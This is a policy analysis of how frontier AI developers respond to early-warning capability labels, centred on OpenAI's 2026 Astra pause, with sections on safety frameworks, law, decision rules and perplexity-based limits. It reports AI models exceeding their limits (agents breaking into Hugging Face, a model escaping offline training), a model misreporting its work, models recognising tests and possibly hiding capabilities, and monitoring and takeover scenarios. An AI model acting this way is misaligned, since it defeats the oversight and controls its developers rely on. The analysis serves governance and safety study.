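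The version in force since July 2026 contains a much narrower promise. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It has also made commitments for when it is confident that other developers are following the same safety recommendations. In all other cases, it "would strongly consider pausing".

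Anthropic's remaining firm obligation to the public is to explain its decisions. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve that explanation if it relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

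OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may count a release as adding little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public.

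METR has drafted a stricter template policy, the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for developers that are still behind the frontier. If a developer can't produce reasonably strong evidence that its model lacks a hazardous capability, it must act as if the model has it, and either add the required safeguards or halt development and deployment until it can. An outside organisation decides which capabilities the developer has ruled out, and approves the safety argument before each scale-up of a leading model. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security is good enough, it must halt frontier development. METR warns that even these measures may be inadequate for companies with the most advanced models.

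| Rules | Model may be near the threshold | Model is at the threshold | Must training stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Assessment and response plan | Safeguards before external release | No, if the weights are secure enough |
| OpenAI | Start work on safeguards | Safeguards before release, and during development at Critical | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified a safeguard standard |
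| Anthropic | Analyse the risk | Keep up safeguards and publish reasons for continuing | Only in limited competitive situations |
| METR's template | Safeguards or a halt | Safeguards or a halt | Yes, until safeguards are in place |

Given OpenAI's doubt about Astra on 7 August 2026, METR's rule would have required the company to stop work on the capabilities of Astra and every comparable model until the safeguards were ready, but OpenAI did less than the rule would have required.

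### What stopped during the Astra pause

OpenAI was already slowing its research before the label. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which runs could resume. Earlier in the week of the label, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

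On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a new set of security rules and let the rest continue. The rules required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

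Eleven days later, some of Astra's training and testing met the rules, but a significant number of runs were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the pause presumably most affected work to make Astra more capable.

The company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. OpenAI says it restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. That was four days before it announced that Astra had reached Critical. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs then.

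Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The instruction to halt development applies to models that reach Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that its model had done so. On that reading, OpenAI did not have to halt until it firmly found that the model had reached Critical, and by then it had strengthened its safeguards. But the framework also calls for "extreme caution" with models only forecast to reach Critical. OpenAI also had not finished its promised update to the framework, which it was still rewriting on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its September announcement lists the safeguards it considered sufficient for Astra but sets no general standard for the next Critical model.

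### Which measures the label caused

OpenAI gave two slightly different explanations of the two-week training pause. On 18 August, it presented the pause as part of its response to the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research. On 1 September, it wrote that the pause came after the incident and was meant to harden its training infrastructure. It is easier to identify what prompted the measures that applied only to Astra.

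| Measure | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Mainly the incident |
| Monitoring of training and tests with tools, for GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger models | Mainly the incident |
| Holding back the largest run until 28 August | Unclear, probably both |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Label |
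| Monitoring of all other use of Astra with tools | Label |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities | The later finding that Astra was Critical |

The label therefore caused less of the slowdown than the timing suggests. OpenAI would probably have paused much of its training in August even if Astra had been no better at hacking than its predecessor. The label's clearest effects were that one model got the strictest security and that monitoring expanded to cover all of that model's work with tools.

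It may also have affected how quickly OpenAI told people. The company published its doubt the morning after it arose, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

### The conditions of Astra's release

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wanted safeguards against people using the model for serious attacks and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To prevent misuse, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks, which are requests written to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers also check for misuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

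OpenAI added a system to guard against unauthorised actions. It checks the model's reasoning and actions, can stop a task automatically, and resembles the monitoring OpenAI uses internally. The company does not regard the system as a substitute for a well-behaved model and hopes that future models will never set it off.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but gave its full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Limiting access had a commercial cost, since OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

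The length of the delay is hard to calculate. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the label, but the delay was shorter than that if the company had originally planned to release it after 7 August. Axios reported at the time that the planned release date was unclear. Part of the delay was due to the Hugging Face incident. For the research itself, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave a figure only for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the share varies a lot by type of work.

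OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would block some work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

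OpenAI did not estimate how often this would happen, but some of it is unavoidable when real attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million tasks are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest. It would stop about 5,000 legitimate tasks, so 98% of the tasks it stopped would be harmless. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and planned to adjust them over time.

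### Restrictions on other models

The response to Anthropic's label for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was much milder. Anthropic released the model straight away with its ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests about weapons, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for reporting ways round the safeguards, and tighter security for the weights. Most users could work as before, because the classifiers targeted a narrow subject. In July 2026, with the label still unresolved, Anthropic was promising to keep these safeguards, or replace them with something at least as robust, for every later model that could help with such weapons.

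For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead restricted access to the model. The company released a safer version in June, which its head of product management described to Axios as "deliberately more conservative". No capability threshold required either step. Anthropic's current policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none specifically for hacking.

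Some of OpenAI's later restrictions had nothing to do with a capability label. In September, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions or report accurately on what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company was apparently more worried about the model acting without permission than about its capabilities. In November, OpenAI still cited the model as an example of one it was holding back.

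A separate incident on 20 September led to a broader halt, in which OpenAI stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. A research model that was supposed to train offline had found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint. Under rules OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. If this alert had top priority, staff should have paused the run much sooner.

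After these incidents, OpenAI relied less on labels to decide when to add safeguards. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It also trained frontier models without live internet access. Even unlabelled models must now pass these reviews, so a failure to issue a label would do less damage than it would have in July.

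Anthropic went furthest in this direction in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The model did not yet exist, so the delay can't have depended on its test scores.

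| Case | Reason | Effect on training | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | "Cannot rule out" label for weapons | None announced | General release, with dangerous requests blocked |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability, with no threshold named | None announced | Approved organisations only |
| Astra, August 2026 | Label, and the Hugging Face incident | Some runs paused for weeks | General release, with full hacking abilities for a few testers |
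| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | None announced for this reason | No public release |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Time to improve security and alignment | Start delayed by at least six weeks | None yet |

The written rules were a poor guide to what the companies did. OpenAI continued some of Astra's training although it had an instruction to halt development at Critical. Anthropic delayed a whole training run after withdrawing its promise to pause. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later, Anthropic was also delaying a model, though for a different reason and not in response to an incident.

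### How much harm the restrictions prevented

Nobody knows whether these restrictions prevented serious harm, because nobody released the same models without them, and a few months without a severe attack would be likely even without the restrictions.

It is also hard to compare restricted models with unrestricted ones, since developers restrict the models they consider most dangerous. If Astra were involved in more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, this could be because Astra is much better at hacking, even if its safeguards stopped most attempts.

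Tests can fill part of the gap. A developer can measure what safeguards add by giving the same testers the same model with its safeguards on and off. OpenAI's comparison of refusal rates is less informative because the two models were trained differently. Even a well-designed test would cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

The effect of the pause itself is even harder to measure, because OpenAI did not train another version of Astra on the original schedule for comparison. The extra weeks may have made the model much safer or hardly changed it. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining. That work must have started well before the label. The pause more plausibly improved the security of the training environment, but the incident of 20 September suggests that the improvements were not enough.

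The harm from restricting access is just as uncertain, since nobody knows how many security flaws defenders would have found with Astra's full abilities. This would be easier to study, because a company that can admit only some qualified applicants to an access programme could choose them at random, then compare how many flaws were fixed by those admitted and those turned away. OpenAI's gradual expansion of access would suit such a trial.

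### What the law requires

California and the EU both require developers to write safety frameworks and follow them, so the companies' own thresholds now have some legal weight. No law in force in either place requires a developer to stop training when it issues an early-warning label.

The EU comes closest to regulating early warnings. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026, five days before the Astra label. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimate when it expects its models to exceed the highest tier they have reached. It may give this estimate as a probability distribution,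 which would be easier to score than the wording of most existing labels.

Signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before going further, for example by adding safeguards or restricting the release. This is the closest thing to a legal duty to respond to a label. But each company chooses its own tiers, so it has considerable control over when the duty applies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers developers sample wording based mainly on this chapter of the code.

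California's SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds and what safeguards they apply. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after having doubts about it, so a summary on that schedule could arrive after the model was public.

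Nearing a capability threshold is not in itself a reportable incident under SB 53. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a large developer.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The risk processes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, apply to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's rule about halting development at Critical may therefore be only a voluntary promise, even though SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it.

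New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with publishing and reporting requirements.

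Neither state law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model or lets a regulator shut one down. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only once the model is on the market, so it could not have used that power to stop Astra's training in August.

When OpenAI issued the label, the Trump administration was still developing a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed selected companies that week, according to Axios. It had not made clear how long a review would take or who would have access to the models. Nor had it defined which models counted as state of the art or set a threshold for risk to the country. OpenAI decided for itself what to pause, when to restart and when to release Astra, and it also made the decision about GPT-6.1 alone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*,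 considered the GPT-6.1 decision right but thought the wrong party had made it.

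## Whether a label should trigger restrictions

Under an automatic rule, OpenAI's label for Astra would have triggered fixed restrictions, leaving the company no choice about what to pause. The restrictions would have stayed until someone showed that the model was safe enough. The argument for such a rule assumes that the harm would be severe, that the label indicates it is likely enough to act on, that the restrictions would avert a good part of it, and that a developer that waits for proof loses the chance to prevent it.

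### The argument for automatic restriction

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

Restrictions can also do harm by delaying the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and if a cure arrives a year late, it can't help the people who die that year. But Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that developers could stop building stronger models without taking away existing ones. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* adds that current models could support years of economic growth.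 A pause would therefore delay only the benefits that require stronger models, though these may include some of the cures.

A label can justify a restriction even if harm is unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. But the label is only evidence of a capability. For harm to follow, someone has to misuse the model, or the model has to act dangerously on its own, and the attempt has to succeed. So a critic can accept the label and still doubt that harm is likely enough to justify a restriction.

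The harm a restriction averts is harder to judge, because similar-sounding measures can have very different effects. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of Anthropic's recent measures and proposals.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late, while research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
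| Wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low and stresses that the others are very uncertain. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers keep those periods in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

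A delay averts harm only if people use the time well. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but now believes that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Either way, a pause of a few weeks gives people time, at most, to improve security or finish some tests.

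The restriction also has to fit the danger. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, has suggested that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would make misuse harder, but it would not stop a model from breaking out of its developer's own systems, as one did at OpenAI in July.

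A developer that waits for proof may lose the chance to prevent harm, depending on what it can still reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't undo attacks already made with it. It can't recall published or stolen weights. It may therefore be reasonable to test a hosted model for a few more weeks before imposing a burdensome restriction. A developer about to publish weights has much less reason to risk waiting, and one worried about the model's own behaviour may need safeguards before its staff use the model at all.

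### A rule for deciding

These premises can be combined in a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability of harm after a label, *L* the loss if the harm happens, *a* the share of the harm that the restriction averts, and *C* the cost of the restriction. The restriction saves *p × L × a* on average, so it is worthwhile when:

p > C / (L × a)

In an invented example, a pause causes a loss of 1 unit, the harm would cause a loss of 50, and the pause would avert 40% of that harm. The pause is justified only if the probability of harm exceeds 1 / (50 × 0.4), or 5%. If 30% of labelled models go on to develop the dangerous capability, and a model with the capability has a 10% chance of causing the harm, the probability is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. The pause would then prevent an average loss of 0.6 units, which is less than the 1 unit it causes, so it isn't justified.

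Limiting access to the model might cost only 0.2 units and avert 30% of the harm. This measure is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.2 / (50 × 0.3), or about 1.3%, which it is here. It would avert 0.45 units of harm on average, more than twice its cost.

The label changes the decision here. In the earlier invented record of 100 assessments, a crossing followed only 2.5% of the assessments without a label. With the same 10% chance of harm after a crossing, the probability of harm from an unlabelled model is 0.25%, which is too low to justify limiting access.

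A large enough loss would justify a pause even without a label. A loss of 50,000 units would do so, because it would lower the bar for the pause to 0.005%. People who think AI threatens human survival may therefore see little point in waiting for a label. Lifland, for example, wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown.

Most of the inputs are guesses.

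| Input | Value in the example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | 30% | Twelve labels, seven of them unresolved |
| Chance of harm from a capable model | 10% | None that is direct, and experts disagree widely about similar risks |
| Loss | 50 | None, because harm on this scale has not happened |
| Share averted | 40% or 30% | Tests of some safeguards, but not of a pause |
| Cost | 1 or 0.2 | Almost no published figures |

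Developers know more about the cost than anyone else. OpenAI has written that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but the formula needs a number.

The conclusion about limiting access is more robust than the one about the pause. With the other inputs fixed, limiting access passes if more than about 13% of labels convert, while the pause needs more than 50%. The final conversion rate for the twelve labels issued so far will be between 17% and 75%, and limiting access would pass anywhere in that range. The chance of harm matters just as much as the conversion rate. Both measures would fail if it were 2% instead of 10%, and both would pass if it were 20%.

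### Matching the response to the evidence

When a developer issues the label, it can take steps that impose little burden and save more burdensome ones, such as a pause, for stronger evidence. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, makes a similar case to governments. It recommends "low-regret" actions, which have little downside if the risks prove overblown. The table compares three responses, again with invented figures and a loss of 50.

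| Response | Cost | Share of harm averted | Bar | Result at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access | 0.2 | 30% | 1.3% | Passes |
| Strengthen security | 0.1 | 10% | 2% | Passes |
| Pause | 1 | 40% | 5% | Fails |

Each restriction weakens the case for the next. Once the developer limits access, only 70% of the expected harm remains. The bar for stronger security then rises to 2.9%, which it barely clears, and the bar for a pause rises to about 7%. A rule that imposed every restriction at once would therefore include some that add very little.

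More testing can show when an expensive step is worthwhile, though it averts no harm by itself. Suppose a follow-up test detects 80% of the models that have the capability and wrongly flags 10% of those that lack it. Of 100 labelled models, 30 have the capability, and the test flags 24 of these along with 7 of the other 70. A flagged model then has a 77% chance of having the capability and a 7.7% chance of causing harm, so a pause is worthwhile even after the developer has limited access. A model the test clears has only a 0.9% chance of causing harm, so the developer can lift the limits.

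This is probably the best use of a label, because it prompts a better test, and cheap safeguards protect people while the test runs. But the developer needs to decide beforehand what to do if the result is inconclusive. According to Rodriguez, Astra recognised about half the time that researchers were testing it, and the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. If a restriction ends whenever a test fails to prove danger, a model that can recognise tests could easily get the restriction lifted by hiding what it can do.

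### Rivals that keep going

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because less careful rivals might set the pace if it paused. An open letter signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies describes the same "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In the letter, which thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole frontier.

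In the decision rule, a rival's gain reduces the share of harm that a pause averts. The pause in the example prevents 0.6 units of harm. If it lets a less careful rival take the lead, adding 0.3 units of expected harm, the net reduction is halved and the bar for pausing rises from 5% to 10%. If the rival adds more than 0.6 units, the pause does more harm than good even if it has no other downside.

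There is some evidence that holding back a model reduces a company's lead. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But the objection holds only if the rivals that benefit are also less careful. If they are equally careful, the pause mostly changes who earns the money. A company is a poor judge of whether its rivals are less careful, because it profits from believing that they are.

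The objection to restrictions is often about China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives several reasons against stopping AI development, the first being that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US has more room to slow down than many people think. Chinese models trail the US frontier by about seven months, and ChinaTalk adds two more months because US companies often keep their best models internal for a while.

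Much of China's progress also depends on learning from leading US models. The top US developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If US companies held back their new models for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, and the lead might hardly change. Limiting US companies' computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

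This is a good answer to the objection about countries, but not to Anthropic's objection, which is about companies. ChinaTalk assumes that the US companies slow down together. A company that pauses alone may have a competitor only a few weeks behind, with its own researchers and a similar amount of computing power.

Amodei's theory is that if a leading company gains recruits or customers by adopting a responsible practice, others will copy it. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same, Outlook India reports. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause. Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence when it leads, and it could lose its lead during a long pause.

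### Models that anyone can run

Restricting one company's model is also of limited use once people can download an equally capable open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

Suppose the danger would otherwise last 24 months, but an open model catches up after seven, which is roughly how far Chinese developers trail. If limiting access works only until then, it averts about 9% of the harm instead of 30%. The bar for limiting access rises from 1.3% to 4.6%, and even this cheap measure no longer meets it.

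That calculation assumes nobody uses the seven months to prepare. In cybersecurity, defenders could find and fix many of the flaws the model would exploit, which would also reduce the harm from the open model when it arrives. In biology, companies that make DNA could start screening their orders. Restrictions can therefore still be useful even though open models make them temporary, but a developer should be able to explain what the extra time is for.

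### Defenders and false alarms

Restrictions can also keep a model from people who would use it for defense. Amodei expects carefully built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. If a restriction prevents ten attacks but also keeps defenders from fixing a flaw that leads to four others, the net reduction is six attacks.

Developers can give defenders access first, as OpenAI did with Astra's full hacking abilities. This works best when a few large organisations maintain the software that everyone uses. It helps less when defence depends on thousands of hospitals and small firms that would never apply to such a programme. Even so, the objection is stronger against a total ban than against limited access.

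Another drawback is that false alarms may lead people to ignore later warnings. A Tech Trenches blogger responded to Anthropic's November delay with "I have heard this song since 2019". One blogger's reaction is weak evidence, and the two studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms do harm.

The rule can also include the cost of lost trust. If each false alarm costs 0.1 units in lost trust and 70% of labels are false alarms, the cost of limiting access rises from 0.2 to 0.27 units. This raises the bar from 1.3% to 1.8%, and the measure still passes. The decision would change only if a false alarm cost more than about 0.36 units, nearly twice as much as the measure itself. A company may also lose trust if it announces a grave danger and then carries on as before.

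### The incentive to label late

An automatic rule burdens the company that issues the label, and that company bears only part of the harm it might cause. If it would bear a tenth of the loss in the example, it counts 5 units instead of 50, and its bar for a pause is 1 / (5 × 0.4), or 50%. The bar for everyone together is 5%. Between 5% and 50%, a pause is worthwhile overall but not for the company, which can avoid it by not issuing the label.

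A developer can avoid the label without lying. It can test later, try less hard to elicit the capability, or raise the alert threshold. It can also reword the capability threshold, as Google did in 2025 between its weapons warning and its verdict. Each change may have a legitimate reason, which makes the motive hard to prove.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that AI companies are more like Boeing than like the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975, because commercial rivals rarely hold back. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the limitations of the 737 Max, and people died as a result. The Asilomar scientists did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks.

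OpenAI published its doubt about Astra within a day, even though it knew this would delay a valuable product. This is weak evidence of how companies would behave if every label automatically stopped their work, because the break-in at Hugging Face had already drawn attention to OpenAI and no rule forced it to pause everything.

### Promises made in advance

One remedy is for a company to choose its response before it knows which model will be affected or how much money is at stake. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, calls this an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, the company will delay it unless certain safeguards are in place. Pistillo describes the main companies' safety policies in similar terms. An early-warning label can serve as an earlier condition that triggers cheaper measures.

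Vague wording weakens a promise of this kind, and current thresholds leave a lot of room for judgement. The British government has recommended defining thresholds by specific, testable observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. If companies took their triggers, or "penultimate redlines", from Pistillo's standard lists of precursors, they could not quietly change the wording.

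The company can also withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did. A commitment therefore needs a penalty for breaking it or for staying silent. Suppose a company thinks its next model has a 30% chance of crossing a threshold, and a label would trigger a restriction that costs the company 1 unit. Staying silent saves it money on average unless the penalty for an unlabelled crossing is more than 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 units. If the restriction costs only 0.2 units, a penalty of about 0.7 units is enough. If outsiders discover only half of all crossings, both penalties have to double.

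Graded responses therefore help twice. They waste less on false alarms, and they give companies less reason to hide a real warning.

### Outside judges

Penalties require someone outside the company to find out what happened. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run Anthropic delayed in November, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is finished. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using new models for capabilities research, but safety research is exempt, and the company decides which projects qualify.

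Amodei proposes embedding evaluators from organisations such as METR inside each company, as bank regulators sometimes do with supervisors in banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its commitments, examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents. They could notice if a start date was delayed or if staff had raised an alert threshold just before a test.

A METR investigation at Anthropic shows what outsiders can add and where their access can still fall short. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read METR's report and Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. But the public version of the report left out some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so readers could not check why she thought so.

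Amodei wants governments to have the power to block releases, and even training and internal use, through a defined administrative process. Lifland supports this but expects the decisions to involve contested judgement calls, because risk assessment is still crude. He would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research than block models when they reach a capability threshold. Computing power is easier to measure than a dangerous capability, and a company can't escape the limit by delaying a label. But the limit would also slow harmless research.

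### A shared limit based on perplexity

Shared limits would address the worry about rivals more directly, because no company would have to stop alone. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers base such limits partly on perplexity, a form of pretraining loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.70 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice between about two equally likely tokens.

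Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and further limits would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. Unlike a label, such a limit can be set without naming the dangerous capability beforehand, which is useful if new abilities appear without warning. Developers could also anticipate reaching the limit, since Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

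On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They argued that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, NDTV Profit reports. They also complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

The proposal is still far from a working rule. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that nobody has specified how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

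Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies. Pachocki admits this, and Microsoft's AI chief has raised it as an objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Each company uses its own test text and training data. A public test text could end up in the training data, but outsiders can't check a score on a private one. An independent body could keep a secret text and score every company's models on it, though it would need access to unreleased models.

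Another difficulty is that nobody knows how low a model's loss can go. It can't reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If the minimum were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13%. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so limits set at equal intervals of loss could become steadily less cautious as models approach it.

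Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data but said a limit on loss was not sufficient, because loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, like GPT-4o and o3, had almost identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, but not an upper one. A label based on loss alone would therefore produce many misses.

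Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models grew. A limit that favoured small models with heavy reinforcement learning might therefore make models less safe. Kaplan cautions that the larger models may score lower simply because they are better at noticing tests.

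These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's alternative includes a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the results, and companies would wait before using a frontier model to develop its successor. The two plans are compatible, since companies could agree to stop when a model reaches either a loss limit or a capability limit. This would catch more of the dangerous models but also cause more false alarms.

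Computing power alone would be a worse measure for such an agreement. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Faisal, so a limit at that level, which California's law uses, would not have covered them. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

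Any shared limit would also need political support. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's help. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown because it could let China catch up, and that Beijing has called the proposals "fearmongering". An agreement among US companies could still stop them from undercutting one another, but how long they could sustain it would depend on how quickly Chinese developers caught up.
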